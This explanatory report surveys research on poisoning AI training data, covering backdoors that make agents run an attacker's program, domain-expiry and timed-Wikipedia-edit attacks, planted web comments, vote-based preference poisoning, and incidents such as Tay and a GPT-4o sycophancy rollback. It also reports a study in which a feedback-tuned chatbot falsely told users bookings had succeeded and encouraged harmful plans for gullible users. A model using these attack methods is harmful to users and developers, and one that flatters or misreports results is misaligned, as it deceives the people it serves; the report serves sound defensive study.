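Results are less reassuring for agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), fine-tuning on clean data reduced a planted backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 40% and 49%. Much of the remaining backdoor behavior survived reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for completing tasks.

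Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor from pretraining to a finished agent. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then used only clean data for fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that would run an attacker's program on the user's computer.

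When the trigger was ordinary-looking text, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, and on a single attempt it did so 50.9% of the time. When the trigger was a rare string, these figures were 10.5% and 1.8%. The results also depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were written. With a different type of document, the 92.7% figure dropped to 3.2%.

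Larger models were more vulnerable. With the ordinary-looking trigger and 32 attempts, the success rate was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters and 51.9% at 1.7 billion, averaged over three runs that varied widely. All the models received the same amounts of poison and clean text, so the comparison shows the effect of model size but cannot separate the effect of poison count from that of poison rate.

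After pretraining, the poisoned models' average benchmark scores were within one point of the clean models' scores, so the benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning. Clean models never issued the command, so the poison caused the behavior.

This attack required far more poison than the gibberish attack. A poisoning rate of 0.1% corresponded to roughly 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 documents, ten times the number in the gibberish experiment, the rare-string trigger worked on just 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. That figure is a very rough estimate, because it comes from a single run and a run with more poison scored lower. Even a small chance that an agent runs an attacker's program could matter if many people use that agent.

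### What the number 250 means

The 250-document attack in the 2025 study by Souly and colleagues made models write gibberish after one particular phrase and left their other output intact. The study didn't show that the backdoor would survive realistic later training. Davies and Gal (2025), who co-wrote the study, said in a short summary that as few as 250 documents can create a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume". heise online's *Data Poison in LLMs* likewise reported that a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough for an attack. Without the limits of the experiments, such statements can suggest that 250 documents will permanently corrupt any model, which the study doesn't support.

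Anthropic, which took part in the research, says it is unclear whether the pattern extends to larger models or more harmful behaviours. The later experiments on agents and tool use test other behaviours, but only on models with at most 7 billion parameters. The largest commercial models are far bigger than the 13-billion-parameter model in the 2025 study, and some current models are also trained on much more text for their size. At one point during pretraining, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 had been trained on 2.17 trillion tokens, or about 68 per parameter. Souly and colleagues used at most about 40 tokens per parameter, and only in their two smaller models.

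The researchers placed the documents directly in the training set, bypassing crawling and curation. According to Anthropic, attackers were already limited more by their access to training data than by the number of documents they could write.

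## How much planted web content reaches a training set

Planted web text reaches a training set only if a crawler visits the page while the text is still there and curation doesn't remove it. Experiments that insert poisoned data directly into the training set skip both steps. Without knowing what share of planted text gets through, we can't tell whether getting 250 poisoned documents into a training set would take a few hundred web pages or many millions. Researchers have estimated this share for several routes.

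### Datasets that change after publication

Image datasets are often too large or too legally risky to distribute as files. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million image web addresses with captions. People who want to train on it download the images themselves, sometimes years after the list was compiled. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out that the images at those addresses can change in the meantime. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying, and whoever buys an expired name decides what appears there.

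"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" examined ten datasets distributed as lists of image links and checked the price of the expired domains in them. For $60 a year, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in any of the ten, or about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. Compiling COYO-700M took nearly a year, so on the day it was released, domains holding 0.1% of its images were already for sale for less than $1,000 in total. To test whether people still downloaded the older datasets, the researchers bought six domains from each, served only error messages and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

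"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" tested whether poisoning a tiny share of a dataset affects the model, using a private copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten categories, it replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, with a single unrelated picture and left the captions unchanged. The trained model put that picture in the wrong category in 60% of cases. The paper found no sign that anybody had carried out such an attack. In one older dataset, the only domain it found that had changed both owner and pictures belonged to a domain trader who was showing advertisements.

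Wikipedia is vulnerable because developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, not on the live site. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but an edit that is present when the snapshot software copies the article stays in that snapshot permanently. The copying follows a regular schedule, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach an article and make an edit shortly before then, leaving volunteers little time to revert it. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but they estimated from 18 months of edit records that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would have entered a snapshot of the English Wikipedia. In other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

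The 6.5% figure is the average chance that an attacker's edit succeeds, assuming one edit per article. It doesn't mean that an attacker could corrupt 6.5% of the encyclopedia, since that would require trying this on every article, and Carlini and colleagues expect editing limits and bans to prevent that.

Six of the image datasets now come with hashes, short fingerprints computed from each file. If a picture has changed, its hash no longer matches and the download software can discard it. But three datasets released after the first version of the study had no hashes. One reason may be that the check also rejects harmless changes, such as resizing. One dataset from 2018 had 3.3 million images, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or waiting a day so that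 the snapshot could include volunteers' corrections. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem, but the study reports no change to the snapshots.

*Olmo 3* reports using a March 2023 Wikipedia snapshot for a 2025 model. The snapshot excludes later vandalism but still contains any that was present when it was taken.

### What happens to a crawled page

Most pretraining text comes from general web crawls, and curation removes most of what the crawlers collect. Software first extracts the main text of each page, dropping menus and the like. Simple rules then reject pages that are, for example, very short, repetitive or full of symbols. A language filter keeps pages in the languages the developer wants, deduplication removes copies, and a classifier scores the remaining pages for quality. The order of these steps varies between developers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that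 removing exact duplicates cut a collection of 245 billion web pages to 97 billion.

The Olmo 3 developers trained their quality classifier to prefer pages that resemble chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations, so a high score doesn't mean a page is accurate. They sorted pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, then drew different amounts from each of the 480 groups. In one example, they discarded the lowest-rated 40% of pages and included the top 5% seven times. A sentence planted on one highly rated page could therefore appear in the training data several times.

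### The odds for a planted comment

Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment planted on someone else's website would reach a training set. They multiplied the probabilities that a crawled page has comments, that the planted comment survives text extraction, and that the page then passes the filters.

They began with 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They posted nothing on live websites. Instead, they took saved copies of the pages, replaced the existing comments with short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and put the copies through the curation software developed for Olmo 3. The planted text survived extraction in 71.9% of cases. Of the pages that reached each filter, 28.8% passed the simple rules, 40.4% the language filters and 47.1% the quality filter. Deduplication made no difference. The share that passed all the filters was

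0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 = 5.5%

and the overall probability was

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.13%

An attacker who tried to comment on 10,000 randomly chosen pages from the crawl would therefore get about 13 comments into the training set. Getting 250 through would take roughly 190,000 attempts (250 / 0.0013). Most of these would fail immediately because the page has no comment section.

The planted comment itself has little effect on whether a page passes the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted comments, a difference Graf and colleagues don't consider significant. Repeatedly revising the planted comments using feedback from the filters didn't significantly improve their survival either. The filters evaluate whole pages, and most of the rejected pages would have failed anyway, often because they weren't in English.

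The researchers compare their figure of 0.13% with Wikipedia's share of the Olmo 3 collection, which is 0.067% of documents. However, the first figure is a share of crawled pages, and the second is a share of the documents left after filtering. If 7.2% of crawled pages pass the filters, 0.13% of crawled pages corresponds to almost 2% of the final documents. This is an extreme case, since it assumes that the attacker has commented on every page that has comments.

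Many of those pages no longer accept new comments, or accept them only from registered users. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, let visitors post without an account. The number of pages in this count doesn't match their main sample, so the 23% is only a rough guide. If it applied to the main sample, the overall probability would drop from 0.13% to 0.03%, and 250 successes would take more than 800,000 attempts. The planted comments could still make up about 0.4% of the final documents, several times Wikipedia's share.

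These figures leave out moderators, spam filters and the chance that a site deletes a comment before the crawler arrives, all of which would lower the success rate. But an attacker could raise it by choosing pages carefully instead of at random. Even if 250 comments survived, they would contain only about 3% as much poisoned text as the 250 documents in the backdoor experiment, because a comment of 37.5 words has about 50 tokens and those documents averaged 1,680.

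### Why advertisements fail, and what rewriting removes

Advertisements also let outsiders put text on many websites, but Graf and colleagues found that this text doesn't reach the training set. A script in the visitor's browser usually fetches the advertisement from an advertising network. Common Crawl saves pages without running their scripts, so it normally records only an empty placeholder. Among more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages, 92.9% were empty and none contained a text advertisement.

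Some crawlers do run the scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in an automated browser, which filled most of the slots. In 75.9% of them, the advertisement sat in a frame from another website, whose contents browsers keep separate from the page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but inspection found only automatic topic links from Google and stray pieces of code. The study left out sponsored articles and other advertisements that site owners insert themselves, which may well end up in the page's text.

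Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. To test the effect of this step, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in pages that had already passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each page in the style of Wikipedia. Random characters meant to teach a model to write gibberish survived in 1.2% of pages, and word-for-word repetitions in 1.0%. A third attack paired a trigger with answers to harmful requests. The trigger survived in 6.7% of pages, but the content of the answers survived in 70%.

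Claims that one brand is better than another survived rewriting in 65.3% of pages. This is expected, since a faithful paraphrase keeps the claims in the original. If a comment falsely says that camels store water in their humps, the rewritten version will too. Rewriting therefore offers some protection against backdoors that rely on odd strings, but little against false statements in ordinary language.

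### Planted pages in real crawls

The estimate for comments relies on simulated planting and a single curation pipeline. In their study of Poison Fountain and crawler tarpits, Zhang and colleagues instead looked for planted text that crawlers had actually collected. They checked eight web addresses that Reddit users had identified as sources of such text. Common Crawl had stored 564 different documents from three of those addresses between January and June 2026. Of these, 14 came from Poison Fountain, 495 from a tarpit called Nepenthes, and 55 from a second tarpit. The total excludes another 4,353 documents from two websites run by the developer of a third tarpit, because no Reddit post had mentioned those sites.

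All three addresses belonged to the developers of the tools. The only independent Poison Fountain site on the list didn't appear in Common Crawl. The search shows that crawlers collect planted pages, but it doesn't suggest that such pages are common.

Zhang and colleagues then searched FineWeb, a public training set made from Common Crawl. Two crawls from 2025 had captured 36 Nepenthes pages, and the researchers found one of them among more than 443 million FineWeb documents. When they ran archived Nepenthes pages through their own reconstruction of the FineWeb pipeline, it kept 3.0% of them. At that rate, about one of the 36 captured pages should reach FineWeb, which is consistent with the search result, though a single page is weak evidence.

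They also compared three public pipelines. The table gives the percentage of documents that survived each one.

| Type of text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain prose | 13.0 | 50.8 | 0.1 |
| Nepenthes pages | 6.7 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Unfiltered pages from Common Crawl | 8.7 | 15.3 | 0.2 |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3 | 55.3 | 0.2 |

The survival rate of Poison Fountain's prose varied about 500-fold between pipelines that prepare web text for training, even though *FLUX* (2026), a paper on such pipelines, describes their core design as largely the same. The 0.13% for comments could therefore be far too high or far too low for another developer's pipeline.

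FineWeb's filters removed genuine technical documentation even more often than Poison Fountain's prose, most of which imitates documentation. Most of the rejections came from a single rule, which requires most words on a page to contain a letter. Zhang and colleagues tested program code with the pipeline of StarCoder2, an open model for programming. The pipeline kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, although two-thirds of a hand-checked sample of the planted code had errors such as broken logic. The planted code would first have to get into public repositories, because StarCoder2's developers didn't collect code from web pages.

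Both groups tested only published pipelines. Outsiders can't repeat their measurements on the proprietary pipelines behind commercial chatbots, because commercial crawler operators don't publish what they fetch or store.

### What surviving comments do to a model

To test whether planted comments would affect a model, Graf and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes on web text mixed with short texts that favoured one brand over another. The three brand pairs were Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 questions with answers, put 40 into the training data and kept 20 for testing. They scored each model by the percentage of tests in which it gave a higher probability to an answer praising the favoured brand than to the same answer with the names swapped.

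They then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations and safety examples. The table shows how many percentage points higher the poisoned models scored than clean models of the same size. The poison rates are shares of pretraining tokens.

| Parameters | Before fine-tuning: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | After fine-tuning: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
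| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

At a poison rate of 0.1%, the largest model moved 19.0 points towards the favoured brand, from 52.5% to 71.5%. After fine-tuning, only 2.6 points remained. With so few test questions, a difference this small could be due to chance, especially as higher poison rates no longer had a clearly larger effect. These results are for planted texts laid out as a dialogue between a user and an assistant. Plain text without speaker labels worked about as well before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning eliminated its effect in the largest model.

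Some backdoors survive similar fine-tuning, probably because the clean examples never contain the trigger. A brand preference has no trigger and affects answers to ordinary questions, which fine-tuning on conversations changes. The test may also exaggerate how much of the effect fine-tuning removed. The questions were laid out like the planted texts before fine-tuning and like a chat afterwards, and the game with false capitals showed that models use a planted claim less when the task looks different from the training text. The layout can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest model kept 40% of the effect despite the same change.

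In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, however, preferences planted at the same 0.1% rate outlasted later training, although some of the models were larger and the later training was different. Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the effect, but their largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue in commercial models.

It is also unclear how many comments would produce these effects in a large training set. Olmo 3's main pretraining mix has about 6 trillion tokens, so even the lowest rate in the table, 0.001%, would require 60 million poisoned tokens, or 1.2 million surviving comments of 50 tokens each. If 0.13% of attempts succeed, an attacker would need to make roughly 900 million.

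Far fewer comments would be enough if the effect depends on the number of poisoned tokens rather than their share of the training data, and the table partly supports this. Each model read about 40 tokens per parameter, so the 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% both received between 260,000 and 285,000 poisoned tokens. Their scores rose by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the poisoned share differed tenfold. That many tokens would fill about 5,000 comments, which would take about 4 million attempts. But the larger model may have learned more from each example, and the experiment didn't vary model size and the amount of clean text separately.

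## Experiments and incidents with user ratings

User ratings don't pass through the crawlers and web filters that keep most planted comments out of training sets. A rating can mislead because the user is dishonest or careless, or sincerely prefers a worse answer.

### From a vote to a changed model

In the standard form of preference tuning, which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes, people rank several of the chatbot's answers, a preference model learns to score answers accordingly, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, converts the scores *s* of two answers into the probability that a rater prefers A to B:

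*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*s*_A − *s*_B))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. During training, the penalty for each comparison is −log *P*, where *P* is the probability the formula gave to the rater's choice. Suppose 1,000 people compare two answers about what camels' humps contain, and 700 prefer "fat" to "water". The total penalty is lowest when the formula gives "fat" a 70% chance, which corresponds to a lead of ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

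Some developers skip the preference model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), one such method, an answer's score is β times the logarithm of the factor by which its probability has changed since tuning began. With β = 0.1, a lead of 0.85 requires the odds of "fat" against "water" to grow by a factor of (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800. A chatbot that started out giving both answers equally often would then say "fat" 99.98% of the time. Training may stop well before that point, but preference tuning can turn a 70% majority into near certainty, whereas pretraining pushes a model towards the proportions in its data. Preference tuning would do the same for "water" if most raters preferred that wrong answer.

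A dishonest user who adds 20 votes for "water" only reduces the share for "fat" from 70% to 68.6%. The same user has more influence when voting for a false answer about a small museum that nobody else asks about. All the comparisons for that question then agree, so a larger lead for the false answer always reduces the penalty, and training keeps increasing the lead for as long as it runs. Thousands of ratings of recipes and homework answers do little to counteract this, because they barely affect the scores of answers about the museum.

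If a fifth of the 1,000 raters are careless and choose at random, the share choosing "fat" drops to 66%, which weakens the preference but doesn't reverse it. Sincere raters can reverse it if they share a misconception.

### What one user's votes could change

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a dishonest user with no special access, who could choose prompts and vote on the chatbot's answers but couldn't write them. Such a user can still plant a falsehood if the model sometimes produces it, by voting for answers that contain it.

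In the main experiments, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 ratings, and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary preferences. The researchers used these ratings to tune Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The tuning method, KTO, learns from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. They then tested the model on ordinary questions. The table shows how often it chose or wrote what the attacker wanted.

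| Planted content | Multiple-choice questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| An invented African animal called a wag | 65% | no clear effect |
| False financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 | 80.7% | no clear effect |
| Code that skips a check of a website's identity | 53% | 60% |

Before the attack, the model chose the false statement about the invented animal 5% of the time and the false news 34% of the time. For code, 53% is close to the 50% expected from choosing randomly between two options, so the 60% for freely written programs is more informative.

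The invented facts and false news hardly appeared in open answers, even when the researchers poisoned 40% of 5,000 ratings. When they poisoned half of 10,000 ratings, 16% of open answers contained the planted content. When they put false answers to plain questions directly into the training data, which an ordinary user can't do, the model repeated them in 93% of open answers. The model could therefore learn such claims, but what it learned from the attacker's unusual prompts mostly didn't carry over to plain questions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that insecure code was easier to plant because the model could already write it and only had to do so more often.

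*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap. After DPO training with 10% poisoned pairs, two models preferred the attacker's answer in nearly all of those pairs, but wrote such answers much less reliably for new prompts.

Diluting the poisoned ratings did little to protect the model on multiple-choice questions. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, it still chose the false news 73% of the time. As with rare triggers, the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their proportion. Hillel and colleagues give the same explanation as in the museum example, that ordinary feedback concerns other subjects and so doesn't cancel the attacker's votes.

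With DPO instead of KTO, the figures for the invented animal were only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. Hillel and colleagues describe the effects as comparable, but 11% is far below the 65% with KTO.

As in other poisoning experiments, the model's score on a general knowledge benchmark hardly changed. The researchers generated the ratings with a program and tuned small models on a few thousand of them, whereas a large chatbot service may collect far more, screen them and combine them with other signals. They also tried their prompts on GPT-5, which produced the requested falsehood 43% of the time, but they couldn't train it. Their results show that votes alone can shift a model's answers for everyone, but not how many votes it would take to shift a commercial chatbot's answers.

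### Careless raters and borrowed answers

Developers also pay people to rate answers, which gives them more control over who rates them. Most of the public evidence about paid raters comes from academic studies on crowdsourcing platforms, and AI companies' own contractors may do better or worse.

*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared how well people and language models judge whether "they" refers to one person or several. The researchers hired 41 crowd workers and had to discard the work of 23. They paid all 41, so the cost of 100 usable examples rose from $40.98 to $93.33. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 paid workers labelled texts from earlier political and social research. They agreed with that research's human coders less often than language models did. Carelessness may explain this, but the workers may also have found the categories harder to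 apply.

Some workers hand the task to a language model. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly and worked on Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. They matched the histories to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to 1.0% of the submissions, and the share hadn't grown over time.

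Earlier figures were much higher. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites one estimate that 30–40% of crowd workers used language models to produce text, and another study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they had used them for open-ended questions. These figures are percentages of people, while the 1% is a percentage of submissions. In the ChatGPT histories, 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but only 13.5% had used it for 2% or more of their submissions. Some earlier estimates also came from tasks that invite language model use, such as summarising scientific texts.

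Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers through crowdsourcing. Forty-four of those 100 had noticed answers written by language models. Most excluded such answers, but six kept at least some without marking them. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

Workers who consult the same chatbot are likely to repeat its mistakes, so their errors can add up like those of the five raters misled by the same comments. At 1% of submissions, chatbot use will seldom change a majority. The risk is greater for a small dataset whose workers happen to include heavy chatbot users, because 21 of the 408 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Without those 21, the overall rate would have been 0.4% instead of 1.0%.

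Current checks do little to discourage the practice. Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and instructions known to forbid AI. Prolific's detector checks only free text, but about half of the assisted submissions involved a choice, a rating or an exact answer. The 1% could be too low, because Sehgal and colleagues didn't see workers' use of other chatbots, or too high for Prolific as a whole, because they studied only regular ChatGPT users.

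Raters may contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one person had rated the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. They also compared the scores that the same person gave to very similar items in two datasets used in research on preference tuning. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs examined in one dataset and 36% in the other. People who passed attention checks also contradicted themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many raters have no settled opinion on such questions and make one up when asked.

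In a dataset of ratings of how harmful requests were, the more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half, so the inconsistencies weren't just random error. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Part of this could be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will automatically look consistent. It is unknown whether a model trained on the filtered ratings would behave better.

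### Sincere ratings that mislead

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained that the update had introduced thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal, and that users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the ratings were probably one of several causes.

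Before release, OpenAI tried the new model with a small share of users, who seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings and by which answers users prefer. Much the same signals had encouraged flattery in training, so a flattering model would do well in both training and the trial. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release.

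In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly tuned Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and received an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when told about the error, so after training the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded. In another task, simulated users wanted support for harmful plans such as drug use or violence. When they rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them.

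The chatbot could learn this even if only 2% of users rewarded it. Suppose 2 of 100 users approve of encouragement and 98 approve of honest advice. A chatbot that encourages everybody gets 2 approvals, one that encourages nobody gets 98, and one that tells the groups apart and responds accordingly gets 100. In the experiment, the model learned to use descriptions of users' personalities to tell the groups apart, and it gave the other 98% appropriate advice. This amounts to an unplanned backdoor triggered by signs of gullibility. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

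Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful encouragement but improved scores on the standard tests. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task this stopped the false claims of success, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. Williams and colleagues tested only simulated users, and they acknowledge that some of the reactions were unrealistic. The experiment shows that training on approval can produce harmful behaviour, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in commercial chatbots.

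Ratings from real users point to a milder version of the problem. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, looked for conversations with the company's Claude chatbot that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to hand over personal judgments and decisions. Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common severe problem, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such effects received a thumbs-up more often than average. The study measured potential rather than actual harm, and the ratings may partly reflect a genuine wish to defer to the chatbot. Even so, the ratings show that users can approve of answers they might later regret following.

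### How developers now use ratings

OpenAI and Meta both still use ratings. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a later account, it promised to test for flattery before releases, and to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if user trials look good. OpenAI still described thumbs data as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

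According to *CharacterFlywheel*, a report on Meta's social chatbots by Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), trained annotators supply the main signal because user reactions remain noisy even after extensive filtering. The team built models to predict several reactions, including thumbs-down and "love", but used only two, a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, to choose answers for fine-tuning. The team considers it an open question how to use such signals directly in reinforcement learning.

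Nie and colleagues also filtered the annotators' comparisons by differences in length and number of emojis, so that the preference model wouldn't learn to reward these superficial features. But the whole process was meant to increase engagement, and the most successful releases raised one measure of it by up to 19.4%. Flattery can also keep people talking, so a developer with this goal needs to check separately whether the answers are honest.

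## Cases from chatbots and search tools in public use

Reports about misled chatbots rarely establish whether a false claim came from the model's training data or from a page the chatbot looked up. An outsider can often work this out from how quickly the claim appeared, whether the answer links to a page that contains it, and whether the chatbot still makes it with search turned off.

### Telling training from retrieval in a live system

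Developers collect pretraining text months before they release a model, and the parameters then usually stay fixed until the next version. If a chatbot repeats a claim one day after somebody invented it, the claim almost certainly came from retrieval. The release date can confirm this, because training before release can't have included a claim that somebody invented later. A long delay is much weaker evidence that the claim came from training, because search tools also find old pages. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, recall that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, recommended adding glue to pizza sauce after finding an 11-year-old joke on Reddit.

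A link in an AI tool's answer is good evidence of retrieval only if the linked page contains the claim. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the journalist Thomas Germain says AI tools sometimes link to pages that don't contain the information. It helps to look for an unusual detail, such as an invented name, that appears both on the page and in the answer. An answer without a link may still come from retrieval, because the software may use a page without citing it.

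Switching search off is the most direct way to check where a claim came from, but reporters rarely describe doing it, and a tool that builds every answer from search results may not allow it. If the claim disappears, it probably came from a retrieved page. If it persists, repeating the question helps to distinguish a learned error from a guess. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different birthdays for one person, which suggests that it was guessing. The question also should not contain the claim. "When did the mayor resign?" implies that the mayor resigned, and a model may repeat this without having learned or retrieved it.

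All this assumes that the parameters stay fixed between versions. Some systems keep learning from their users, so a sudden change in those systems can come from training.

### Tay and the spam filters

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had learned to flatter users, partly from ratings that users gave sincerely. With Microsoft's chatbot Tay and Google's spam filter, some users deliberately tried to mislead the systems.

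Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated a teenager's style, on 23 March 2016. Users set out to make it offensive, and within hours it was posting racist messages and praise for Hitler. Microsoft withdrew it after about 16 hours. Two days after the release, Peter Lee of Microsoft Research blamed a coordinated attack by some users who exploited a vulnerability, but he didn't describe the vulnerability.

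Some of what Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted required no learning, although people often cite it as the classic case of a chatbot corrupted by its training data. Many of its worst messages came from a function that repeated whatever a user wrote after the words "repeat after me". Other replies weren't copies. When somebody asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler. Tay may have learned this from users that day, but Microsoft had also built it partly from public text, which could have contained similar phrases.

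How quickly Tay became offensive doesn't help to decide between these explanations, because Microsoft had advertised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. It would help more to know whether users who took no part in the attack began to get offensive answers to neutral questions that Tay had answered harmlessly at launch. Microsoft never published the records that would show this, so nobody outside the company can say how much Tay learned.

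There is better evidence that attackers were targeting training in the case of spam filters, because email services do train them on users' reports. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, wrote in 2018 that spammers regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting large amounts of spam as legitimate mail. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

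Suppose a new spam campaign reaches 10,000 people, and 50 of them report it. If the spammers use another 200 accounts that received the messages to mark them as legitimate, 80% of the reports about this campaign are false. A filter that counted every report equally would learn to let the messages through. Millions of correct reports about other campaigns would do little to prevent this, because they concern different messages. Bursztein's account shows that spammers tried this method, but not how much spam got through as a result.

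Attackers can also exploit honest spam reports by sending spam full of words from ordinary mail. This is clean-label poisoning, because the spam is correctly labeled. Stern, Mason and Shepherd tested it at Dalhousie University in 2004 by adding common English words to the spam in a filter's training and test data. The share of messages classified as spam that really were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

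### The invented hot-dog champion

In February 2026 Germain, who works for the BBC, published an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a contest in South Dakota that never took place. He invented some of the other competitors, and the rest were colleagues who had agreed to let him use their names. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that the article took him 20 minutes to write.

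Germain told Scientific American that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. According to Newser, Anthropic's Claude was the only chatbot the hoax didn't fool. A day is far too short for a developer to collect the page, train a model on it and release the model, so the tools must have retrieved the page when answering. A second hoax, about traffic police who excel at Hula-Hooping, also points to retrieval. When the presenter typed the topic into Google during the interview, the AI Overview brought up Germain's website and named two officers he had made up.

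Germain had chosen a subject without competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data show a flat line for searches on it. A search for hot-dog-eating technology journalists returns his page and hardly anything else, so the model has no other account to compare with his. Similarly, in the backdoor experiments, clean training text never contradicts what the model learns about a rare trigger.

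Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider was the next to try. She published an article about a later contest that she had supposedly won, but the AI tool she tested still named Germain as champion. He suspects that his claim had more support by then because several blog posts and his own BBC article had repeated it, although the BBC article described it as false. If he is right, reporting on a hoax can make it more prominent in AI search, but one failed attempt is weak evidence.

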